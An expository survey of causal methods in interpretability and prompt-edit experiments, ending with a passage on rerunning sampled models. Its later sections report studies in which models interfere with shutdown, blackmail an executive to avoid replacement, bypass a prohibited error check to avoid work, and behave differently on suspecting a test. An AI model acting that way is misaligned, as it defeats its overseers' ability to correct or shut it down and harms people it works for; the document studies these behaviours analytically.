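Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a backup part starting to work when another fails is an influence that was already present in the intact model. They gave four language models true and false statements and found in each a core of one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the model's total effect on the verdict. They varied the core's signal in steps instead of simply removing it, with the strength λ running from +1 (its original value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement). At each step they measured how much a later part r contributed to the correct verdict.

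If r switched on only when the core failed, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found something close to a straight line:

$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$

Here *own* is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly r responds to the core's signal. When γ is negative, r is a counterweight, meaning that it helps the correct verdict less as the core's signal gets stronger. Many counterweights work against the correct verdict in the intact model. One neuron in the model Gemma contributed −2.1 to the verdict in the intact model and +3.9 when the researchers reversed the core's signal strongly enough. When an ablation weakens the core, this opposition weakens too, so the margin falls less than expected and it looks as though another part has started to compensate.

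Of 81 later parts that the core could affect, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, the pattern held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, all of them counterweights. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. Another smooth curve might fit equally well, so the evidence against a sudden switch is stronger than the evidence for an exactly straight line.

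On both accounts, the model would have given much the same output without the main heads, but the accounts differ on what the other heads were doing in the original run. One treats them as backups, which contribute nothing until the main heads are removed, as in preemption. On the other, they were counterweights already lowering the margin, so calling them spares misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

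### Zero is not the same as nothing

Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can mislead, because this may not remove the neuron's signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. On the true statement, setting the neuron to 0 moves it past its value for the false one, which reverses the signal. On the false statement, 0 is twice as far from the midpoint as 2, so the ablation doubles the signal it was supposed to remove.

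Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where two kinds of ablation gave conflicting results. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected twelve neurons that had a large effect when zeroed. Zeroing all twelve cut the right answer's margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions, so they passed the usual checks. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect.

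The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. A typical activation had a size of about 2.5 and differed from its average on the other questions by only about 0.1. Zeroing therefore removed a constant signal that the model relied on, while replacing the activations with values from another question left that signal in place. The margin depended on the neurons being active at roughly their usual level, but there was no sign that it depended on information they carried about a particular city. A researcher who had tried only zeroing might have wrongly concluded that the neurons were specific to Paris.

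### How few neurons change an answer

Yavuz's main experiment follows up an example from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. A model answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons related to *The Lion King*, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows the group mattered, but not whether all 18 neurons had to be removed to change the answer.

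Yavuz built similar two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 2 billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, counting each question once per model. Replacing the activations of twelve random neurons never had this effect.

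Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all:

| Model | Questions where all twelve changed the answer | Smallest subset that changed it, across questions | Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

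Replacing a single neuron was enough to change the answer in 8 of the 28 cases, and replacing four or fewer was enough in 21. For the Lion King question, the smallest subsets had four, eight and seven neurons. Separate subsets that each changed the answer were more common when the model's original margin was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

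If replacing either of two separate groups turns "Scar" into "Simba", the original answer depended on both groups staying as they were, which is closer to the opposite of overdetermination. Each group is a but-for condition of "Scar", relative to those replacement values. In the terms used earlier for input features, the groups are contrastive sets, so any group of neurons that guarantees "Scar" must include at least one member of each. The results show that the full group was neither the smallest group the answer depended on nor the only one.

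The experiment also gives evidence about whether effects inside a network add up, as Mueller suggested they usually do. The summed effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets quite well, although the subsets' effects were about 20% smaller than the sums. This suggests that the neurons are partly redundant, but not so redundant that testing one alone would show no effect. However, Yavuz mostly chose neurons that had measurable effects alone, which would tend to exclude fully redundant ones.

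Part of the change in margin also came from disruption alone. Activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin almost to zero, although they carried no information about Simba. The neurons may therefore have been necessary for "Scar" without being where the model stores "Simba".

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often want to explain a behaviour in general, not just one answer, so they look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out the behaviour. They usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it and checking whether what remains still performs the task. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, and many circuits can pass.

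In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that performed the task perfectly. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to describe each circuit as a set of logical operations. Larger networks usually had far more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

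These are toy networks, but Makou and colleagues found different circuits for the same task in language models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy part of an earlier sequence. After seeing a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers used a standard algorithm that tests the connections between a network's parts and removes each one that can be corrupted with barely any change in the output. They ran it on words of different frequencies, with several samples for each frequency, and obtained 75 circuits from five models. In the largest model, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of their combined connections.

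Each circuit nevertheless looked necessary. When Makou and colleagues corrupted all the connections in a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. The three-feature model from earlier shows how several different circuits can all look necessary for the same behaviour. Features a and b are enough for a yes, and so are a and c. Removing either pair turns the yes into a no, because both pairs contain a. Each pair therefore passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity, although neither b nor c is a but-for condition when all three features are present. The whole network also passes both tests, since removing all of it stops the behaviour.

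The copying circuits also had a common core. In the four larger models, a core limited to connections that appeared in the circuits from all five word conditions lost accuracy, but a core of connections that appeared in at least three recovered at least 99% of that loss. Connections found under only one condition achieved nothing by themselves. An ablation accuracy of 0% therefore supports the claim that the model needed something in the circuit, but not that it needed each connection.

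A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers define "everything outside the circuit." Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any part of the circuit, including those the algorithm rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are different samples of one underlying mechanism. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disagrees that this holds in general. Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (completing sentences like the one about Mary and John) fixed and varied the choices an analyst has to make, such as how to corrupt the rest of the network and how to measure success. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits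 shared 4% of their connections. The behaviour was located mainly in the early layers in 48% of the circuits and mainly in the late layers in 44%.

Mahale tested whether these circuits at least behaved alike by comparing which sentences each one got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, almost exactly what their accuracy alone would produce. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of the circuits were poor explanations, but they don't fully account for this result. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and the least accurate group was right only about half the time, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

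The same check weakens one of Makou and colleagues' arguments. In the four larger models, pairs of their circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, so two of them would agree about 79% to 92% of the time even if their errors were independent. Their case depends more on a different experiment, which moved activations between inputs with common words and inputs with rare ones. In the four larger models, at least 94% of outputs then followed the input that had supplied the activations.

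Both studies may be right about their own settings, since one varied the words and the other varied the method. Their disagreement changes little for claims of necessity. Whether or not the circuits are versions of one mechanism, an analyst who finds a single circuit can't tell which of its connections were necessary.

### Proofs about circuits

Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs leaves open what happens on the others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to close this gap. For a circuit C in a network f, they prove that

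$\forall z \in Z:\; \lVert f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f(z) \rVert \leq \delta$

In words, for every input z in the range Z, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's when everything outside the circuit is fixed at the replacement values α. A second version, which can also be proved, keeps the input fixed and varies the replacement values over everything the network could produce on inputs in the range. The stated range of variation then includes the choice of replacement values, which would otherwise depend on the analyst's habits.

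Ordinary circuits in small image classifiers often failed this standard. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance when the inputs varied. Of the circuits found by replacing parts with zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% stayed within it when the replacement values varied. The method of Hadad and colleagues guarantees that all its circuits stay within the tolerance, and they were similar in size to the ordinary ones. It took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit on average, while the ordinary methods took at most about a second, and the networks were far smaller than any current language model.

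Their guarantee covers sufficiency, and their toy example shows why it can't simply be turned into a claim of necessity. A network has six parts whose outputs combine by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first part outputs the input x₂, and the second and third both output the input x₁. The other three cancel out, so the network's output is always x₂. In the circuit made of the first three parts, removing the second makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, because nothing cancels the third. Removing only the third has the same effect. But if we remove both, the first part alone still gives the right answer.

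Removing one part at a time would suggest that all three are needed. That is true of this circuit, but the second part is needed only to cancel the third. The second part is also a but-for condition of the full network's output on inputs where x₁ is 1, even though another circuit works without it. For input features, a necessary feature had to belong to every sufficient set. That rule fails here because the circuit has to work only when the removed parts are set to zero, rather than for every value they could take.

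Hadad and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the circuit must also work for a wide enough range of replacement values, including every mixture of values that the parts could take on different inputs. Adding parts to a working circuit then never breaks it, and removing parts one by one leads to a circuit that contains no smaller working circuit. Other circuits of this kind may exist, so a part's presence in one doesn't make that part a but-for condition.

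### Whether patching can show necessity

Joshi and colleagues interpret patching more strictly than most researchers who use it. They argue that a patching experiment shows only that changing a part is sufficient to shift the model's output on average. Claims of necessity are counterfactuals about specific inputs, and they regard such claims as largely unverifiable without further evidence.

An average effect can't show whether a part of the network was necessary for a particular output. Suppose that overwriting a part turns yes into no on half of the prompts and no into yes on the other half. The overall share of yes answers doesn't change, so the part seems to have no effect, even though it was a but-for condition of the answer on every prompt. But researchers calculate the average by running each prompt with and without the change, so they already have the individual results and only have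 to report them.

For a single prompt, the counterfactual seems verifiable, because researchers can rerun the model with one activation changed, just as they can with a changed input. Ahmad and colleagues treat each run as a deterministic causal model whose only outside influence is the prompt. Mueller, one of Joshi's co-authors, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives the same answer as a counterfactual. It seems to do so for the model's next-token score whenever the claim specifies which part is changed, its replacement value and what happens to the other parts.

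The difficulty lies in making those choices. Joshi and colleagues write the necessity of a set of parts S for an output y on an input x₀ as

$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$

which means that the output would be different if the activations of S were set to zero. This formula already makes a choice that may decide the answer. In Yavuz's experiment with capital cities, zeroing the twelve neurons changed the margin and replacing them with values from another question didn't. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero a poor choice unless it is the part's normal resting value. An average can be just as artificial. If the activations of two neurons always lie somewhere on a circle, their average is at the centre, a combination that never occurs.

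"Without the neuron" is less clear than "without the match" in a question about a forest fire, because a neuron always has some activation and the experimenter must choose a value to replace it. The experimenter must also choose what happens to the parts that respond to the change. In GPT-2 small, backup heads can take over when the heads that normally supply the name are removed. Letting the backup heads take over and freezing them at their original activations are both exact counterfactuals, but they lead to different conclusions about the heads that were removed.

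Part of Joshi and colleagues' objection still holds. A successful patch doesn't show that a circuit is the only one, or that an activation stands for a concept such as refusal. But it can support a necessity claim about one answer if the claim is specific enough. For example, it could support the claim that Qwen3-1.7B would have preferred "Simba" to "Scar" if four particular neurons had taken the values they take when the model is asked who the main character is, with every later layer recalculated. Saying only that those four neurons were necessary for the answer leaves out the replacement values, which could change the result of the test.

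## Editing a language model's prompt and measuring its behaviour

Anyone who can use a language model can edit its prompt to test whether an instruction or a detail was necessary for what the model did. Unlike overwriting an activation, this doesn't require access to the weights or a choice of replacement value. The method also works for agents, which are language models that act over many steps by running commands or using software.

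### Comparing rates under two prompts

A prompt-edit experiment has three steps:

1. Write two versions of the prompt that differ in one factor, such as a patient's gender or the presence of an instruction.
2. Sample many responses to each version.
3. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

For example, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test by Hopman and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, facing deletion, used blackmail in 86% of runs. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

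These two rates limit the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that a run with blackmail would not have contained it without the instruction. Out of every 100 runs with the instruction, 86 contain blackmail. Without the instruction, 18 in 100 do, so at most 18 of the 86 would have contained it anyway, and at least 68 of the 86 (79%) depended on the instruction. At most 82 of the 86 (95%) depended on it, because only 82 runs in 100 are free of blackmail without the instruction. The rates can't narrow this range further because they don't show which runs would have changed. If an edit removes a behaviour completely, both limits rise to 100%, and every run that showed the behaviour depended on what the edit changed.

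Removing an instruction from a prompt removes its meaning, but also shortens the prompt and alters the words around the gap, which makes it harder to say what changed.

### Every edit also changes the wording

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped every gendered word in 919 medical exam questions where the patient's gender should make no difference to the diagnosis. A version of the model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be chance, so the 14.9% figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

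Researchers who study causation in medicine have also met this problem. If a treatment can be carried out in several ways that have different effects, "the effect of the treatment" has no single value. Prompt edits always have this problem, because the only way to change a patient's gender in a prompt is to change words, and different words may change the output by different amounts. The same problem arose with replacement values for activations inside the network.

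The individual counterfactuals can still be true. If an answer changed when "male" became "female", "male" was a but-for condition of that answer, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. But for many of the same answers, the choice between two synonyms may also have been a but-for condition. Someone who says "the model chose this diagnosis because the patient is a man" implies that gender mattered in a way that an arbitrary choice of words did not. A flip rate of 14.9% can't support that without a comparison to the flip rate for arbitrary rewording.

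The comparison doesn't always remove the effect. On a larger version with 70 billion weights, the gender swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

### A paraphrase of the same size

A fair baseline has to change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether patients could manage their symptoms at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough rewrite would therefore make the swap's effect look too small, and a baseline that changes less text than the edit would make the edit's effect look too large.

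They match the sizes separately for each prompt:

1. Measure what share of the tokens the edit changes.
2. Ask another language model to paraphrase the original prompt while changing the same share.
3. Check the result, and try again up to 50 times until the two shares are within half a percentage point of each other.
4. If no attempt comes close enough, use the closest one that doesn't change more than the edit did.

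One of the prompts is a 58-token message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" in the description of the ache.

The statistical test then compares the two changes prompt by prompt. Write $p_i$ for an original prompt, $p_i'$ for the edited version, $p_i''$ for the paraphrase, and d for the distance between the model's outputs on two prompts. The test uses the differences

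$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$

and asks whether their average is greater than zero by more than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some prompts leave the model close to undecided, so that almost any change flips the answer. Such a prompt will tend to raise both distances, and the subtraction removes much of that shared sensitivity.

Yang and colleagues used this test to revisit MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions from which an earlier study had concluded that language models respond to patients' gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four edits (swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain phrases and adding colourful language), three yes-or-no questions about treatment, two Llama models and five ways of measuring the change. Only 5 results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. All 5 were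 for colourful language on the smaller model, and none were for gender.

Even those five need some caution. Adding colourful language often rewrites more than half of a description. When an edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases matched its size within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. This makes adding colourful language look more powerful than it is. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched.

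Rerunning the unchanged prompt is a weaker baseline than paraphrasing it, because it shows how much the answers vary through random draws alone and not how much rewording changes them. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded this random variation, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

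### Why probabilities reveal more than flips

A flip rate counts only the changes that cross a decision boundary. If an edit lowers the probability of a yes from 0.95 to 0.85, the model's most likely answer is still yes and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For output probabilities P and Q, with M as the average of the two, it is

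$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the change from 0.95 to 0.85 it is about 0.02. In simulations where Yang and colleagues set the size of the effect themselves, this measure reliably found moderate effects that the flip rate mostly missed.

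The difference is clearest on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B to name the profession of each person in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, and swapped the gendered words. The swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. But making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average, which would take a 50% chance down to about 38%. Most answers were too far from the decision boundary for a shift of this size to change them. Gender therefore had a consistent influence on the model but was a but-for condition of very few answers.

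A comparison that ignores the direction of a change can also miss bias. DiscrimEval is a set of 70 decisions about people in which the model recommends yes or no. On the larger Llama model, changing the person described from white to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by one unit on average. Yet neither this change nor any of the 13 others to race, gender or age moved the outputs significantly more than a matched paraphrase did. The tests measured only how far the outputs moved. Paraphrases that raised the log-odds for some decisions and lowered them for others could move the outputs as much as a change of race that raised them for nearly all, but only the change of race would favour one group. Yang and colleagues also tested direction on Bias-in-Bios, but not on DiscrimEval. They describe their null results as a failure to distinguish the edit from the baseline, so the DiscrimEval result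 does not show that the model has no racial bias.

To check whether the baseline was too strict, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline.

Measures based on probabilities need short, fixed answers and access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. They also miss differences in tone or helpfulness that appear only in longer responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies longer responses using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. It scores the responses with a reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer. But the reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described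 someone white or male, so the edit affected the reward model as well as the model being tested. One of the paper's training methods addresses this by rewriting both responses to refer to the same group and scoring them under the same prompt. The paper also found that standard reinforcement learning improved responses overall but widened the gap in quality between groups.

### A dispute about shutdown

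Researchers also edit prompts to find out why a model did something alarming. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues) gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or merely confused, and these problems need different fixes.

The best-known dispute of this kind began when Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some models interfered with a shutdown during a task. If the models were trying to preserve themselves, their behaviour would be a serious warning about more capable systems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by the interpretability researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, proposes a simpler explanation.

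In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro requested maths problems one at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would shut down the machine. Complying meant making that request immediately. The researchers ran each of these conditions 1,000 times:

| What the model was working under | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
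| No mention of a shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. The researchers counted anything other than an immediate request as non-compliance, including an attempt by Gemini to submit its answers early, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini interfered with the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

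The researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without making clear which request took priority. The behaviour vanished when the researchers specified the priority, and also when they moved the shutdown to the end so that the requests no longer conflicted. If the model had a strong drive to survive, the warning about being wiped should have brought the behaviour back.

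A one-week replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, used Palisade's software and found a similar drop in interference for o4-mini, from about 15% of runs to none. With only 100 runs per condition, a true rate of up to about 3% could have produced no cases. For Gemini, with 1,000 runs, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.3%.

However, the instruction that worked changed more than the priority. In some of its earlier failures, Gemini had stopped requesting problems, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown, so the researchers also told it to keep making requests. Either addition or both could have caused the rise from 84% to 100%, and there was no paraphrase baseline to show how much rewording alone would change the result.

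Palisade's own results suggest that wording matters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of Palisade's runs when they had no instruction to allow it. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that it applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. When it said that it took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, and these too worked less well than the prompts the researchers had written themselves. A paraphrase is unlikely to produce a fall from 67% to 2%, but a baseline would help in interpreting smaller differences between similar instructions.

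### An instruction can override a motive

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the experiment could not support its intended conclusion. A capable model may work out that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, but still give more weight to an explicit instruction. The instruction would stop the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it. Similarly, an employee who stays late because the manager insists may still want to go home. The commenter also doubted that developers could write a separate instruction against every harmful means to a goal.

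One of the post's authors replied that a model might resist a particular shutdown either because it would prevent a particular task or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The author thought the wish to finish the task, together with a readiness to follow instructions, explained all the results. A general tendency could also exist, but it wasn't needed to explain them. The commenter answered that the distinction offered little comfort, because a model that reasons this way about a maths task could reason the same way about much larger goals.

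We can see why the experiment doesn't settle this by working out what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Priority unclear, task unfinished | Shutdown clearly takes priority | Task already finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model aims only to finish the task and follow instructions | Often resists | Complies | Complies |
| It also has a survival motive stronger than its instructions | Resists | Resists | Resists |
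| It also has a survival motive weaker than its instructions | Often resists | Complies | Complies |

The results are strong evidence against a survival motive that outweighs the instructions, at least in this setting, but they fit the other two explanations equally well. The DeepMind researchers accept that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain, and say the environment is too noisy to measure one. Preferring the simpler explanation is reasonable, but because of a general principle about explanations, not because of the measured rates.

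Palisade has since said that the two groups largely agree. It says that both attribute the behaviour mostly to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that it never claimed to have found a general survival motive. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* similarly suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks. Palisade still disputes that an instruction giving shutdown priority eliminates the resistance in every model. It also points out that a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour, so readers should ask how many prompts the researchers tried before one worked. The same question applies to finding the behaviour, which Palisade says it did on roughly its second attempt.

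The edits show that the behaviour was avoidable and depended on certain conditions. For Gemini, the absence of a clear priority was a but-for condition of the non-compliance in essentially every run, relative to the instruction that the DeepMind researchers added. The unfinished task was another, relative to a shutdown that came later. Both are features of the situation in which Gemini acted, not a motive for acting.

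Thorstad also argues that these experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI system would resist a shutdown needed to prevent a catastrophe. Leaving the model on would not have caused significant harm in any of them, and most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model out of thirteen. All of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

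### Blackmail without a goal conflict

If a conflict with an assigned task explains resistance to shutdown, removing the conflict should remove similar behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested this in a fictional company. A model with access to the company's emails learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

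In some versions, the model also had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Anthropic then removed this conflict by giving the model no explicit goal and stating in the emails that its replacement would have the same aims but perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. The goal conflict was therefore not necessary for blackmail in general, as long as the threat of replacement remained, although it could still have been a but-for condition of some individual runs.

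This is better evidence for self-preservation than the maths experiment, because the model had no unfinished task to protect, but it does not rule out other motives. Some of the models' written reasoning treated self-preservation as important in itself. In other runs, the stated reasons were that the model had served the company well and so its replacement must be a mistake, that nobody could verify the new system's aims, or that an executive who was having an affair could not be trusted. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. Another way to test these possibilities is to rerun a model from different points in its reasoning.

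Removing one factor leaves all the others in place. In a blackmail test of this kind, Hopman and colleagues measured blackmail in 86% of runs with a single line of the prompt and 18% without it, which shows how much one line can contribute. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives and nudges like these can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artefact of the test. Still, 18% is not a negligible rate, and the line can't explain the blackmail that occurred without it.

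### Grading the edits

Varying a factor by degrees can show how the behaviour depends on it, whereas only adding or removing the factor gives just two rates. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied factors by degrees in choices where a model must either do something harmful or give up a goal. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare pairs of goals by how bad it would be to lose them, and pairs of harms by how severe they were, then used these comparisons to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. Adding the effects of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in how the model resolved conflicts kept aside for testing.

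In that model, a more important goal shifts the choice towards harm by roughly the same amount whatever the harm is. The goals from the best-known safety tests lie near the middle of the scale, so a reported rate, such as a blackmail rate, depends on the goal the researchers assigned and would rise or fall if they chose a more or less important one.

Jaipersaud and Creager also show that a falling rate can have two causes. They write the share of runs that end in harm as

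$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm or refusal}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{harm or refusal})$

The remaining runs end in neither harm nor refusal, for example because the model never finds the relevant email or because it passes the matter to someone else. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 10 end in harm, 10 in refusal and 80 in neither. The rate of harm is only 10%, but the model chose harm in half of the runs in which it made a choice. In the simulated office tasks, rates were low mostly because many runs never reached a choice, and making the model discover more of the facts for itself lowered the rate further. An edit to the prompt may therefore halve the rate of blackmail without changing the model's preference. These results cover one model, but anyone who reports a rate can divide the runs in the same way.

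### Testing a motive with several predictions

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the general problem as "behavior underdetermines motivation", and recommends working out what each possible motive predicts and then testing those predictions. In its main example, the agent Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to add an automatic error check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained so many errors that the check blocked the agent's own work. In 13% of runs, the agent bypassed the check in a way the prompt prohibited, and it often remarked in its reasoning on how much work it would be to fix everything.

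The researchers tested three predictions:

- If the agent was avoiding work, it should get round the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors.
- If it had misunderstood what the user wanted, it should sometimes recommend leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outsider. It never did.
- If it knew that the developer would disapprove and was acting against the developer, it should try to conceal what it had done. When the agent could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it was no more likely to choose the narrow review after breaking the rule.

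They concluded that the agent was lazy, meaning that the amount of work drove its behaviour, but that they had no substantial evidence of anything worse. This is much more informative than finding one instruction that stops the behaviour, because laziness and misunderstanding predicted different results and only laziness fitted. The lack of evidence for concealment is less conclusive, since the agent might have recognised the choice of reviewer as a test. Designing such edits takes a lot of human effort. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reduces that effort by having an AI agent find odd behaviour and test explanations of it.

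### When the model suspects a test

The same worry applies to the shutdown experiment. The Google DeepMind researchers used a language model to classify what Gemini wrote in its chain of thought just after the shutdown notice. Among the runs in which Gemini didn't comply, it wrote that the notice might be part of the challenge in 33% of those without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one.

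The second figure comes from far fewer runs, 160 compared with 930. Multiplying each figure by its number of runs shows that the advance instruction cut the non-compliant runs in which the model didn't remark that the shutdown might be a puzzle from about 620 to about 18, while those with such a remark fell only from about 310 to 140. Most of the remaining non-compliance therefore came from runs with the remark. The remark need not have caused the behaviour, since a chain of thought can leave out what produced an action. But the pattern suggests that a more explicit instruction might also work by making clear what kind of exercise the model is in.

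That makes it hard to apply the rates to ordinary use, where the model may have no reason to suspect a puzzle. A test could understate misconduct, because a model that recognises it may behave better than it otherwise would. It could also overstate misconduct, since *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misconduct and deliberately engaged in it. Jaipersaud and Creager found that adding a fictional story to a plainly stated choice made their model more likely to refuse, but largely preserved the ranking of conflicts by how likely they were to end in harm. A test may therefore be a better guide to which situations are risky than to how often a model will misbehave in them.

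Editing the prompt from a real incident would avoid the artificial setting, but a company must have saved the full message history and the state of the files at the time. Even then, the agent may have used outside services that nobody can restore to their earlier state, so the rerun would differ from the original in more than the edit.

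## Rerunning a model that chooses its words at random

Even if a company could restore every file and message from an incident, a rerun might turn out differently, because a language model usually draws its words at random. Before each draw, the sampling program turns the logits of the possible next tokens into probabilities. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token i, its probability is

$P(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$

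where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Many programs also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. Because each token affects the ones after it, one unlikely draw near the start can send the whole response in another direction.

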